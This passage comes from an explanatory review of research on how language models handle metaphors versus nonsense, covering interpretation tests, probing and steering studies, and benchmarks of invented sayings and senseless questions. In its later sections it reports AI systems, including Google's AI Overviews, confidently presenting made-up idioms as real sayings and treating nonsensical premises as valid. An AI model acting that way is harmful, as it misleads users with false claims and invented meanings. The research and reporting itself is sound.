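| Paraphrases without the metaphor | 2.52 | 2.73 |
| Metaphor, no reasoning | 2.49 | 3.71 |
| Metaphor, with an irrelevant fact | 2.55 | 3.58 |
| Names the target and source | 2.63 | 3.84 |
| Identifies the speaker's question | 2.76 | 3.74 |
| Finds a shared property | 2.72 | 3.68 |

DaVinci scored slightly above chance without seeing the metaphor, so the wording of the paraphrases contained some clues to the correct answer, but most of its success depended on the metaphor. The theories made little difference. They raised Curie's score slightly, and DaVinci did best when the examples named only the target and source.

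Curie's choice also didn't always follow from its reasoning. Given "love is a flower", it wrote that a flower is beautiful and then chose "love is an emotion" over "love is beautiful and grows".

### GPT-4 on metaphors from Serbian poems

The best-known favourable result came a year later, in *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors* (Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak, 2023). The paper first tested GPT-4 on Fig-QA, a multiple-choice test that includes the gym example. GPT-4 scored 91.3%, compared with 94.4% for people and 68.4% for GPT-3. On 3.35% of the items, GPT-4 answered that neither option was right, and the researchers counted these answers as wrong. On the remaining items, its accuracy was also about 94.4%.

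Part of the improvement over GPT-3 comes from a change in method, because earlier researchers compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the two paraphrases instead of asking it to choose. The items were also easy. In the journal version, Ichien and colleagues (2024) note that many are similes, such as "The government plan is as expensive as a hundred mansions". That sentence includes the property, expense, that a reader would have to infer from a metaphor.

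For a harder test they needed good metaphors that GPT-4 had not seen. A literary expert collected metaphors from Serbian poems of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and the researchers put 55 of them into the form "X is Y" and had them translated into English. They then looked for signs that GPT-4 already knew them:

- They asked about two publications that discussed some of the metaphors. GPT-4 recognized one but could not quote any metaphor from it.
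- They listed 65 of the poems, in Serbian. GPT-4 claimed it could analyse 14, but when the researchers removed the lines containing the metaphors, it could not restore them.
- They searched the web for the exact English wording and found 19 of the 55 metaphors in pages from before 2022.

These checks make simple recall unlikely but can't rule it out, since a model may have learned from a text that it can't reproduce, and a web search for exact wording would miss similar metaphors. Comparing the 19 metaphors found online with the rest is more useful. Both GPT-4 and people did better on those 19, but GPT-4's advantage over people was not detectably larger on them than on the others.

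The human participants were 39 psychology students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who took part for course credit. For each sentence, the students and GPT-4 were asked to interpret the "expression", and the instructions did not use the word "metaphor". Three other students, who did not know that a machine was involved, scored the answers. An interpretation earned 2 points if it aptly applied properties of the source to the target, 1 if the properties were less appropriate, and 0 if it was blank or made no comparison.

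GPT-4's average score was higher than every student's, although the statistical evidence for its advantage was not strong (p = 0.045). The students were working for course credit and may not have tried very hard. Even so, the shortcuts available in multiple-choice tests do not easily explain the result, because GPT-4 had no options to choose from.

The researchers also reversed the metaphors, producing sentences such as "a butterfly is a man". Half of people's interpretations restored the original direction, for example by explaining how a man goes through phases of growth. GPT-4 did this for 56% of the reversed sentences, and mostly for the same ones as people (a correlation of 0.79). Sometimes it found a new meaning instead, as when it took "a sad theatre is a cemetery" to mean that a place once full of emotion can become desolate. Reversal lowered the scores of both GPT-4 and people.

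In a smaller study, the poet and editor Koon Woon graded GPT-4's interpretations of eight short poems, six of them unpublished. He had written three of the poems himself. He rated seven of the interpretations excellent and one good. He had not been told that a machine wrote the interpretations, but by the end he suspected it, and he compared them to a beautiful meal "without zesty taste".

Later tests required more precise answers. *Automatic Extraction of Metaphoric Analogies from Literary Texts* tested whether models could name the four terms of a metaphor's underlying analogy. GPT-4 found all the stated terms 61% of the time. Its suggestions for unstated terms scored an average of 1.21 out of 2, compared with 0.75 for the open model Mixtral 8x22B. One metaphor compared written laws, which catch the poor and weak, to spiders' webs. GPT-4 suggested "small insects" as the missing term, while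 Mixtral suggested "spiders".

The 61% probably understates GPT-4's ability. The automatic marking rejected "actors" where Shakespeare wrote "players", and trained annotators often disagreed about complete sets of terms.

### Shared words and sentence length

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They tested seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters on 4,315 sentence pairs from five collections. For each pair, the model judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. They then had another model, Command R+, rewrite the metaphorical sentences literally, and repeated the test.

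If metaphor were the main difficulty, the literal versions should have been easier. Averaged over the five collections, however, every model did slightly better on the metaphors when it had a detailed prompt. The best model, Qwen2.5 72B, averaged 90.7% on the metaphors and 86.4% on the literal versions. (These averages include Fig-QA, which the published averages omit for four of the models.)

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri attribute the difference to surface features. They measured word overlap by counting how many characters one would have to change to turn the first sentence into the second, so a lower count means more overlap. The table gives Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy and the average number of changes:

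| Collection | Accuracy: metaphors | Accuracy: literal versions | Changes: metaphors | Changes: literal versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4% | 88.6% | 6 | 24 |
| IMPLI | 95.0% | 87.6% | 12 | 35 |
| FLUTE | 87.5% | 86.7% | 24 | 37 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2% | 80.6% | 27 | 36 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5% | 88.6% | 101 | 108 |

In every collection, rewriting made the two sentences less alike, and accuracy fell. The rewritten sentences were also slightly longer. In the first four collections, which researchers had built largely by replacing words, accuracy on the original metaphors fell as the number of changes rose.

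Meta4XNLI doesn't fit this pattern. Its sentences come from more natural text, are about twice as long as those in the other collections and have by far the least overlap, but the model did better on them than on Fig-QA or FLUTE. The character count is also hard to compare across collections, because long sentences have more characters to change.

Some of the fall in accuracy came from the rewriting. Command R+ changed a sentence about a woman who was Chanel's "muse" to say that she worked as a model, so the second sentence of the pair, "She was Chanel's muse", no longer followed. Qwen2.5 correctly answered that it didn't, but this was counted as wrong because the original label had not changed. Other rewritten sentences still contained a metaphor, such as "her mind is very sharp".

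The results therefore show that these models can handle metaphors about as well as the supposedly literal versions, at least in this format. Establishing that overlap caused this success would require a controlled test that varies the overlap while keeping the meaning fixed. Metaphor also seems to have caused some difficulty on Fig-QA, where the four smallest models did better on the literal versions, while the three largest did better on the metaphors.

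Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri did not test the strongest models available, and they limited answers to five tokens, so the models could not write out any reasoning. Larger models generally did better, and a leading commercial model might have done better still. But a higher score would not settle the dispute, because a stronger model may also be better at exploiting shared words.

### Apt and inapt paraphrases

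*Dissecting Incongruity* (Tong, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, describes a test designed to expose superficial reading. The test gives the model a sentence from ordinary English and two replacements for its metaphorical word, and the model must say whether the first, the second, both or neither would work. In a sentence about Mark's "progress up the company ladder", for example, "hierarchy" preserves the meaning of "ladder", but "steps" does not fit because it relates to a literal ladder.

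Tong collected suggestions from English speakers, selected the best and added inapt words from the literal sense of each metaphor. This produced 1,492 items, each with two words, based on 728 sentences. Exactly one word was apt in 1,072 items, neither in 375 and both in 45. A model that guessed at random among the four possible answers would score 25%. A model that always chose exactly one word, but picked it at random, would score about 36%.

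None of the three models tested reached 36%. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 averaged between 16% and 23%, depending on how Tong presented the task. Two versions of Meta's first LLaMA model averaged between 10% and 33%. GPT-3.5 and the larger LLaMA often accepted both words when at least one was inapt. This suggests that they accepted paraphrases too readily, which would explain their below-chance scores.

By a standard measure of similarity, the apt words tended to be closer to the metaphorical word than the inapt ones were. A program that always chose the closer word might have done quite well, so the low scores do not show that the models preferred words with similar meanings.

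In another of Tong's tests, models had to supply a replacement word. GPT-3.5's first five suggestions included only 32% of the words that people had given. Some of its other suggestions were still good answers. For example, it replaced "repulsive" with "odious", while people had suggested words like "disgusting" and "revolting".

Tong ran the paraphrase tests before GPT-4 came out, so they are weak evidence about recent models. In *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026), newer open models scored between about 70% and 86% on a different interpretation test, after seeing four solved examples. Tong also tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could identify why a writer had used a metaphor. It chose the right purpose from a list of nine only 43% of the time, or 45% with five examples. This is harder than identifying what the metaphor means, because a reader can understand "the blanket of gases that surrounds the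 earth" without deciding whether its main purpose is to explain or to create a picture.

More recent models also did poorly in *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which gave them four interpretations to choose from instead of two. Seven models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, scored between 46% and 52%. Ye and colleagues call this near chance, although guessing among four options would give 25%.

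The scores are still surprisingly low. For "This blanket is as insulating as a wet tissue", the right answer was that the blanket does not keep the speaker warm, and the three wrong answers were all versions of the claim that it does. GPT-4 scored 51% with these four options, but 91% when Ichien and colleagues gave it two options for metaphors from the same collection. Adding two more versions of the wrong answer should not make a metaphor much harder to understand, so the low score may reflect a problem with the test.

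Ye and colleagues also tried to score free explanations automatically. They converted each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and treated the list as a point in space. For each metaphor, they drew a plane through the points for the correct interpretation, the opposite interpretation and a literal paraphrase. An explanation far from the plane was probably about the wrong property. For example, one model took "the monks had the honor of a lawyer" to mean that the monks had the privilege of legal representation, when the intended meaning was that they were not honorable.

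A human judge gave explanations near the plane an average score of 1.96 out of 2 and distant ones 0.84, so the distance is informative. But the opposite interpretation also lies on the plane, so a model that called the monks very honorable could get a perfect distance score while reversing the meaning.

### Why interpretation does not show discrimination

All these tests measure how well a model reads metaphors. None measures how often it would give an equally confident reading of nonsense. Two invented models show why this matters. Assume that judges accept every reading the models give of a metaphor:

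| | Metaphors given a reading | Nonsense given a reading | Ratio | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 10% | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| Model B | 95% | 90% | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Model B would outscore Model A on an ordinary interpretation test. But Model B explains nearly everything, so an explanation from it is almost no evidence that a sentence means anything. An explanation from Model A is much better evidence, because Model A explains metaphors 8.8 times as often as nonsense.

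Model B's good readings are still evidence that it can interpret metaphors. If it explains that "a cemetery is a sad theatre" presents burial as a final act before an audience, it has connected the two domains correctly, whatever it does with other sentences. But these readings are not evidence that it can recognize when there is nothing to interpret.

A request to interpret a sentence also implies that the sentence has a meaning. A helpful person might invent one too, as the students did with the reversed metaphors. The students and GPT-4 could have been inferring what a speaker probably meant, or they could have been willing to make sense of anything. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it included no sentences that should be impossible to interpret, and the instructions didn't mention that a sentence could be called meaningless.

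### A test with matched nonsense

A better test would use newly written metaphors and pair each one with a senseless sentence that has the same grammar and source:

1. Write pairs in which word association doesn't favour the metaphor, such as "His politeness was a rented tuxedo" and "His cufflink was a rented tuxedo".
2. Ask people to find a meaning for each supposedly senseless sentence, with plenty of time and a helpful context. Remove the sentences for which they succeed.
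3. Give models and a separate group of people one sentence at a time, mixed with literal ones. Ask what each means, if anything.
4. Have judges score the readings without knowing who wrote them. Then show the judges each reading without its sentence and ask which of several sentences it explains.

The last step guards against vague answers. "It shows that appearances can be temporary" would fit both the politeness and the cufflink, whereas "he was only polite while he needed to impress people" fits only the politeness. Researchers should report results for metaphors and nonsense separately, along with d-prime.

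The second step is essential because contexts raised people's ratings of odd sentences about three-quarters of the time in the study by Olsen and Padó. If a sentence makes sense only within a particular story, the best response may be to ask for more context.

Existing studies use parts of this design. Tong's test lets a model reject both paraphrases, but the original sentence always makes sense. Ye and colleagues asked models whether sentences were metaphorical, before and after replacing the metaphorical word with a related word of the wrong part of speech, as in "The council complainant by case stated". DeepSeek-R1 called 29% of the original sentences and 46% of the damaged ones metaphorical, and GPT-4 called 35% and 44% metaphorical. The models may therefore treat some kinds of oddness as a sign of metaphor, although the damaged set was less than half the size of the original and may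 have differed in other ways. When the researchers shuffled all the words, both models called only about one sentence in eight metaphorical.

The German researcher Christoph Heilig found that OpenAI's GPT models often rated pseudo-literary nonsense as good writing, even with their reasoning features switched on, according to AFP's *ChatGPT gives high rank to meaningless sentences, sparking academic concern* (2026). Better reasoning may therefore not prevent a model from accepting nonsense. But rating prose is a different task from explaining it, and a model might rate a sentence's style highly yet label the sentence meaningless if asked to paraphrase it.

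## What has been found inside the models

The evidence described so far comes from the probabilities, ratings and explanations that models produce. A model could separate metaphor from nonsense internally and still give a poor answer. Researchers can check for this by examining the numbers a model computes as it processes a sentence. This requires access to the model's parameters, so they study open models rather than the strongest commercial ones.

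### Probing, patching and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, usually a few thousand, for every token. Researchers call this list an activation. Activations depend on context, so "dry" has a different activation in "the wit is dry" than in "the skin is dry".

A probe is a simple calculation that reads a property from activations. One way to make a probe is to average the activations for many metaphorical sentences, do the same for literal sentences, and subtract:

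d = mean(metaphorical) − mean(literal)

The difference, d, is a direction in the space of possible activations. The probe scores a new sentence by multiplying each number in its activation by the matching number in d and adding up the results. If activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for metaphors and (1, 2) for literal sentences, d would be (2, −1). The average metaphor would score 5 and the average literal sentence would score 0. A sentence with the activation (1, 3) would score −1, so the probe would classify it as literal.

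A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Two other methods test this by changing the activations. In activation patching, researchers save an activation from one sentence, insert it while the model processes another, and see whether the answer changes. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction:

new activation = old activation + α × d

With α = 1, the activation (1, 3) becomes (3, 2), which scores 4 and which the probe classifies as metaphorical. If the model's answer also changes, the direction has some influence on the model's behaviour.

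### A direction for metaphor

*The Geometry of Metaphor*, from October 2026, applied these methods to seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. In the identification task, a model labelled short sentences such as "The wit is dry" as literal or metaphoric. In the interpretation task, it labelled a paraphrase of a metaphor as apt or inapt. Each prompt began with four solved examples.

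To find where a model represents the difference between literal and metaphorical sentences, the researchers patched activations between pairs such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry", one token and one layer at a time. Patching strongly affected the model's label at the word that differed, at the colon just before the model's answer, and at the end of the sentence (its last word and full stop). The first two were unsurprising. The full stop mattered most about a third of the way through each model, at layer 11 in the smaller Llama model and layer 29 in the larger one. When the researchers plotted the activations at the full stop, literal and metaphorical sentences fell into mostly separate groups.

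They then steered the models with the difference between the two averages. The table shows accuracy before steering, followed by two effects of steering:

| Model | Identifies adjective metaphors | Identifies noun metaphors | Judges paraphrases | Wrong labels corrected | Literal definitions made figurative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 87% | 85% | 75% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 84% | 73% | 54% | 44% |
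| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 91% | 86% | 57% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% | 65% | 77% | 64% | 52% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 87% | 88% | 80% | 72% | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86% | 82% | 70% | 62% | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93% | 89% | 82% | 88% | 29% |

The corrected labels show that the direction affects the model's labelling, but not that steering improves understanding, because the researchers already knew the right label and pushed the model towards it. Steering was less reliable at overturning correct labels. It changed 75% of the smaller Llama model's "literal" labels for the noun sentences, but only 8% of the larger one's. In the interpretation task, it turned between 4% and 19% of correct "inapt" labels into "apt" in the four models with reported figures.

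For the last column, the models defined an adjective as used in a sentence, and the researchers steered every word of the definition with α = 5. Steering changed the smaller Llama model's definition of "icy", describing a pavement, from "extremely cold and slippery" to "extremely cold and unfriendly". Steering from figurative to literal worked less often, between 3% and 28% of the time.

The same direction partly carried over from one kind of metaphor to another. The researchers measured the gap between the probabilities of the two labels and calculated how far steering moved it:

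effect = (gap after steering − gap before) / (gap for the other class − gap before)

An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that literal sentences get the labels that metaphors usually get. In the smaller Llama model, a direction computed from noun metaphors had an effect of 0.67 on literal adjective sentences, compared with 0.47 for the direction computed from adjectives. In the larger Llama model, the noun direction's effect was 0.17.

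A second method gave similar evidence. The researchers trained a program to find 16 or 32 directions that would reverse the label when swapped between sentences. This worked on 64% to 84% of new sentences, depending on the model. Directions learned from eight kinds of adjective at once, such as temperature, taste and texture adjectives, usually worked better than directions learned from one kind. In Gemma 2 9B, this remained true for six of the eight kinds when the researchers reduced the training data. These models therefore seem to represent something that many metaphors share.

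The end of the sentence or paraphrase mattered in both tasks, but it is still unknown whether one direction serves both. The researchers computed a separate direction for apt versus inapt paraphrases and never tried either direction on the other task.

### Metaphor or mere oddness

The direction may distinguish odd word combinations from ordinary ones, rather than metaphorical sentences from literal ones. In the adjective sentences, the literal noun is often physical, like skin, and the metaphorical one abstract, like wit. In the noun sentences, the metaphor ends in a noun ("The breeze is ice") and its literal partner in an adjective ("The breeze is cold"). Neither difference can easily explain why a direction from one set works on the other. But both sets of metaphors also combine words in less common ways than their literal partners do, and so do senseless sentences like "The longitude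 is dry". The study included no senseless sentences, so it did not test whether the direction would group them with metaphors.

The steered definitions have the same ambiguity. One defined "heated", as used of a washer, as having a high temperature, "often due to strong emotions". A washer has no emotions, so the definition is nonsense, but the language model that judged the definitions could only label them literal or metaphorical, and it labelled this one metaphorical. One researcher labelled 100 definitions with "incorrect" as a third option and agreed with the model on 79%.

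The results of Ye and colleagues for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 already suggested that oddness alone can make a model more likely to answer "metaphorical". Their other five models also gave that answer more often when the key word was the wrong part of speech:

| Model | Original metaphors | Wrong part of speech | Key word moved to the start | All words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 24% | 19% | 23% |
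| Qwen-Turbo | 30% | 34% | 25% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 37% | 31% | 8% |
| o3-mini | 30% | 39% | 25% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 54% | 52% | 50% |

Llama 3.1 8B labeled about half the sentences metaphorical whatever their word order, so its answers were probably random. Most of the other models rarely applied the label to shuffled words. They seem more likely to label a sentence metaphorical when a single word is misplaced than when all the words are out of order.

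In another experiment, Ye and colleagues asked the models for literal replacements for a metaphorical word, such as "appealed", both in its sentence and on its own. They also asked for metaphorical replacements for literal words. The lists produced with and without a sentence had overlap scores of 65% to 82%. In the first version of the paper, they concluded that models rely on stored associations between words and make little use of context. In the revised version, they say only that the models' word choices are stable, and leave open how this interacts with context.

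The caution is justified, because the measure is lenient. As the first version defines it, two lists of twenty words get full marks if they share even one word. People would probably also suggest "petitioned" for "appealed" whether or not they saw the sentence. DeepSeek-R1's score for replacing metaphorical words fell from 81% to 75% when the metaphors were new, so context may have mattered slightly more for those.

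Ye and colleagues' other measure is the distance of an explanation from a plane of meaning. A separate OpenAI program turned the written explanations into numbers, so the distances are not evidence about these models' activations. The average distance ranged from 0.18 for GPT-4o to 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's first version reported that 15% to 25% of the output was conceptually irrelevant, apparently by treating such averages as percentages. A distance of 0.2 doesn't mean that one explanation in five is wrong, and the revised version treats the distances as useful only for comparison.

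### Impossible and inconceivable events

Research on the plausibility of events comes closer to nonsense. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for directions that separate four kinds of event:

- **Probable:** chilling a drink using ice
- **Improbable:** chilling a drink using snow
- **Impossible:** chilling a drink using fire
- **Inconceivable:** chilling a drink using yesterday

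An impossible event breaks a law of nature, while an inconceivable one could not happen even in a world with different laws, because its description breaks a rule about what kind of thing a word can combine with.

The researchers computed a direction for each pair of categories from activations at the final full stop, then tested the directions on sentences from other experiments. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions sorted pairs of sentences at least as well as the sentences' probabilities did. One difficult pair was "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" and the same sentence with "traveler". Microscopes are more closely related to research, but only a traveler could fund it. Sentence probabilities were systematically wrong on pairs like this, while the directions separated them reliably.

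Inconceivable events were the easiest to separate from the rest. The distinction appeared in smaller models, in earlier layers and earlier in training than the finer ones, such as improbable against impossible. The directions also helped to predict how people would classify sentences, including what share of them would call a sentence "total nonsense". The next table gives some of Lepori and colleagues' examples, with predictions based on Gemma 2 9B:

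| Someone is about to… | People who said "possible" | Predicted from activations | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The comparison slightly favours activations, because they provided three numbers for each sentence and the probability provided only one. But three randomly chosen directions did worse than the three the researchers computed.

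These results weaken the claim that models cannot tell sense from nonsense, since even fairly small models contain information about one kind of nonsense. A model may still fail to use that information when it answers. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with factual errors, where activations contain information about whether an answer is true even when the model gives a false one. Their error detectors transferred only between tasks that needed similar skills, so a direction that works on several sets of sentences may fail on a new kind of sentence.

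Metaphors would be a new and difficult kind of sentence for Lepori and colleagues' directions. "She devoured the novel" breaks a rule about combining words, since novels are not food, but it makes sense. Linguists have long used such violations as a sign of metaphor. The researchers computed their directions using inconceivable sentences that put an abstract thing where a physical one belongs, such as "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh". A probe of this kind could therefore reject the metaphor "His politeness was a rented tuxedo", which also treats something abstract as a physical object, and accept the nonsensical "His cufflink was a rented tuxedo", which doesn't.

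The researchers' own steering examples suggest the same problem. Gemma 2 2B normally completed "Someone fed the child with a" with words like "spoon". After the researchers steered it towards the inconceivable, its completions included "smile", both for this sentence and for one about fixing a car. Both sentences make sense, because "with a smile" can describe how someone does something. Steering made the completions more abstract, but not all of them were senseless.

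Lepori and colleagues suggest that the difference between impossible and inconceivable events may depend on imagination, because scores along the direction that separates the two correlated with how easily people could picture a sentence. The scores also correlated with how much a sentence made people think of physical objects, so the direction may partly measure concreteness.

Researchers could test the model's internals using matched pairs like the tuxedo sentences, if the pairs were also matched for concreteness. They would compute a direction from some pairs, test it on pairs with new words, and then steer the model with it to see whether the model stops offering interpretations of nonsense.

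### Signs of a mapping between domains

One study bears on whether models contain anything like the mappings in theories of metaphor. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) listed matching concepts for three of Lakoff and Johnson's conceptual metaphors: ARGUMENT IS WAR, IDEAS ARE FOOD and IMPORTANCE IS SIZE. For ARGUMENT IS WAR, they matched "attack" with "criticise" and "surrender" with "concede". They computed a direction for each concept from texts that used it literally, leaving out phrases like "attack her argument".

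Cowley and colleagues did not expect "attack" and "criticise" to have similar directions. They asked whether the concepts of war stand in the same arrangement as those of argument. They first subtracted one concept from another within a domain and called the result a move:

move from attack to surrender = v(surrender) − v(attack)

Researchers measured how similar each move in war was to every other, and did the same for argument. If the two domains are arranged alike, two similar moves in war should correspond to two similar moves in argument. They compared the two similarity rankings, then shuffled which war moves were paired with which argument moves to see how much agreement would arise by chance.

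All three metaphors showed more agreement than expected by chance in Gemma 2 2B and in two models with 32 billion parameters. The result for IDEAS ARE FOOD was fragile, because at one layer of Gemma it lost statistical significance when the researchers removed a single pair of concepts. Corresponding moves pointed in nearly unrelated directions, so although the domains had similar arrangements, they did not share one common feature.

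This resembles Gentner's idea that analogy depends on relations, not on how alike the objects are. The alignment also existed when the text contained no metaphor, which fits Lakoff and Johnson's view that people store such mappings. But some of the alignment has simpler explanations. Nearly all the matched concepts for war and argument pair a verb with a verb or a noun with a noun, and shuffling the pairs breaks up that pattern. Size and importance are both scales from low to high, so size might align equally well with a scale that has no metaphorical link to it, such as age.

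Cowley and colleagues also tested analogies between professions, in which a doctor corresponds to a lawyer and a patient to a client. Only two of the ten pairs of professions aligned better than chance. If models could map ordinary analogies but not metaphors, the professions should have aligned better than the metaphors did. The comparison is weak, though, because each profession had only six roles, and the researchers think the professions may be too similar for their method to work.

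They also say that they have not shown that models use the alignment. The alignment also doesn't favour mapping over blending, since a blend needs a mapping between its inputs too. Evidence for blending would have to come from a model processing a metaphor, for example if its activations represented incompetence for "this surgeon is a butcher" but not for surgeons or butchers separately. Even that would not decide between the two theories, because mapping theory can also account for the incompetence.

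## Chatbots and search engines faced with invented sayings and senseless questions

In April 2025, many people tested search engines by typing in made-up sayings and posted the answers online. Researchers have since built larger tests of whether AI systems object to nonsense, but few of the test items are metaphors.

### "You can't lick a badger twice"

Google shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above some search results. Users discovered that searching for an invented phrase followed by "meaning" could produce an explanation of it. The software developer Simon Willison thinks a user of the social network Threads noticed this first. The historian Greg Jenner then tried "you can't lick a badger twice". According to Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025), the Overview confidently gave the meaning as "you can't trick someone twice".

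Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* lists five more examples, and Willison supplied the last one in this table:

| Invented saying | Explanation in the AI Overview |
|---|---|
| You can't golf without a fish | You can't play without the right equipment, such as a ball |
| You can't open a peanut butter jar with two left feet | You can't do something that requires skill or dexterity |
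| You can't marry pizza | Marriage is a commitment between two people, not to a food |
| Rope won't pull a dead fish | Force isn't enough without cooperation |
| Eat the biggest chalupa first | Start a large challenge with its biggest part |
| A swan won't prevent a hurricane | Something small and harmless can't stop something powerful |

The Overview about the swan included two links to articles about "black swans", a term for rare and unexpected events. Willison called the links completely unrelated and thought they made the answer look more credible than it was. Android Authority noticed that one results page showed both an explanation of a phrase and a notice that no results matched its exact wording.

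Google replied that its systems respond to "nonsensical or 'false premise' searches" with the most relevant results they can find. It called subjects with little relevant web content "data voids" and said it had made changes to limit AI Overviews on them. Those changes affect when an Overview appears, so they could reduce the number of bad explanations without making the model better at recognizing an invented saying.

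Nobody reported how often an Overview gave no explanation for an invented saying. Users had good reason to post a serious explanation of a saying about pizza and marriage, but little reason to post a result without one, so the examples show that the problem existed but not how common it was.

### Three separate faults

An AI Overview could wrongly present an invented saying as one that people use, assign a meaning to words that have little or none, or treat a false assumption in the user's question as true.

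The clearest fault was claiming that the sayings existed. The Overview called a phrase Willison had just made up "the saying" and explained what it emphasizes. Someone learning English might believe this false claim and start using the phrase.

The interpretations themselves are easier to defend. "Lick" can mean "defeat" in informal English, and the badger sentence has the form of a proverb, so someone who took it as a new metaphor could reasonably read it as something close to "once bitten, twice shy". Engadget called this reading "a logical attempt" and said the failure was in assuming that the phrase was an established one.

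Several of the other phrases make literal sense. A swan can't prevent a hurricane, and a person can eat the biggest chalupa first. When a literally true but pointless remark sounds like a proverb, a listener will naturally look for a more general lesson. The Overview's explanation of the golf phrase is harder to defend because it relies on an invented resemblance: a golf ball "might be seen as a 'fish' due to its shape".

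Accepting the user's premise is a more understandable mistake, because asking what a phrase means implies that it means something. A friend asked the same question might also offer a guess, but would probably add that they had never heard the phrase. A good Overview would likewise report that it couldn't find the saying, then suggest what a speaker might mean by it. As with the interpretation tests, a good interpretation wouldn't show that the system can recognize nonsense.

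### Invented Persian proverbs

*FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tests whether models can recognize that a saying doesn't exist. It uses 200 fake Persian idioms and proverbs, including some made by altering real ones. One replaces "moon" with "sun" in "the moon won't stay behind the clouds", and another reverses "a wise enemy is better than a foolish friend". Both new sentences are easy to understand, so a model can't reject them as nonsense and has to know which sayings Persian speakers use.

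The researchers asked each model about every fake saying in two ways. The table shows how often the model accepted a fake as real, and how often it gave the same verdict under both wordings:

| Model | Accepted when asked "Is it fake?" | Accepted when asked "Is it real?" | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.5% | 7.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.0% | 4.5% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.5% | 2.5% | 61.0% |
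| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.0% | 3.5% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.5% | 45.0% | 63.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.5% | 72.0% | 75.5% |

DeepSeek-V3 usually answered "no" to both questions, which was wrong for the first and right for the second. But the paper's appendix swaps the two wordings, so the model may instead have usually answered "yes". Either way, its verdict depended heavily on the wording. The test included no real sayings, so a model that called everything fake would have scored perfectly.

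Qwen3 was among the better models at rejecting fake idioms, but when Hosseini and colleagues asked it for Persian equivalents of English idioms, 94% of its answers were invented phrases or word-for-word translations. They suggest that the model didn't know enough real Persian idioms to find the right one.

### BullshitBench

Many invented proverbs have a reasonable interpretation, so they are a poor test of whether a model will object to nonsense. Peter Gostev's *BullshitBench v2* (2026), published under the name petergpt, instead has 100 questions that combine real technical terms in senseless ways and have no sensible answer. Forty are about software, and 15 each are about finance, law, medicine and physics. An invented question in the same style would be "What tensile strength, in megapascals, should our refund policy have?"

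Gostev used 13 techniques to write the questions. One, "plausible nonexistent framework", presumably means asking the model to apply a method that sounds credible but does not exist. Others include "misapplied mechanism", "nested nonsense" and "specificity trap". The question about the refund policy would probably count as a misapplied mechanism, because it applies a measure of materials to a set of rules.

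Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each grade every answer. They give 2 points for clearly rejecting the premise, 1 for raising problems but still working with the premise, and 0 for treating the nonsense as valid. The answer's score is the average of the three grades. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, reports that the judges agree about 80% of the time.

Arena's account of the results covers 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The share of questions that they clearly rejected ranged from 2% to 91%. The next table compares an earlier model from each of three developers with that developer's best result:

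| Developer | Earlier model | Clear rejections | Best model | Clear rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 12% | GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15% | Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |

Among other developers' models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 scored 78% and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 67%, but DeepSeek V3.2 scored 13% and Mistral Large scored 2%. Larger models tended to do better, though DeepSeek V3.2 is larger than Qwen 3.5. Arena suggests that the differences come from how developers train their models.

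According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic's models changed first. Arena says that OpenAI and Google have not improved much, but GPT-5.4 rejected four times as many questions as GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Pro rejected three times as many as Gemini 2.0 Flash. The rejection rate then fell to 37% with Google's next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

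On 7 May 2026 Gostev added results for the chat version of GPT-5.5. Of 100 questions, the model clearly rejected 34, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. It clearly rejected only 8 (15%) of the 55 general questions in the benchmark's first version, so the score depends a good deal on the kind of nonsense. Developers have released newer models since then.

All the questions in BullshitBench are senseless, so a model that rejected every question, sensible or not, would score 100%, and the results don't measure how often the best models reject odd but reasonable questions.

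### Noticing nonsense and answering anyway

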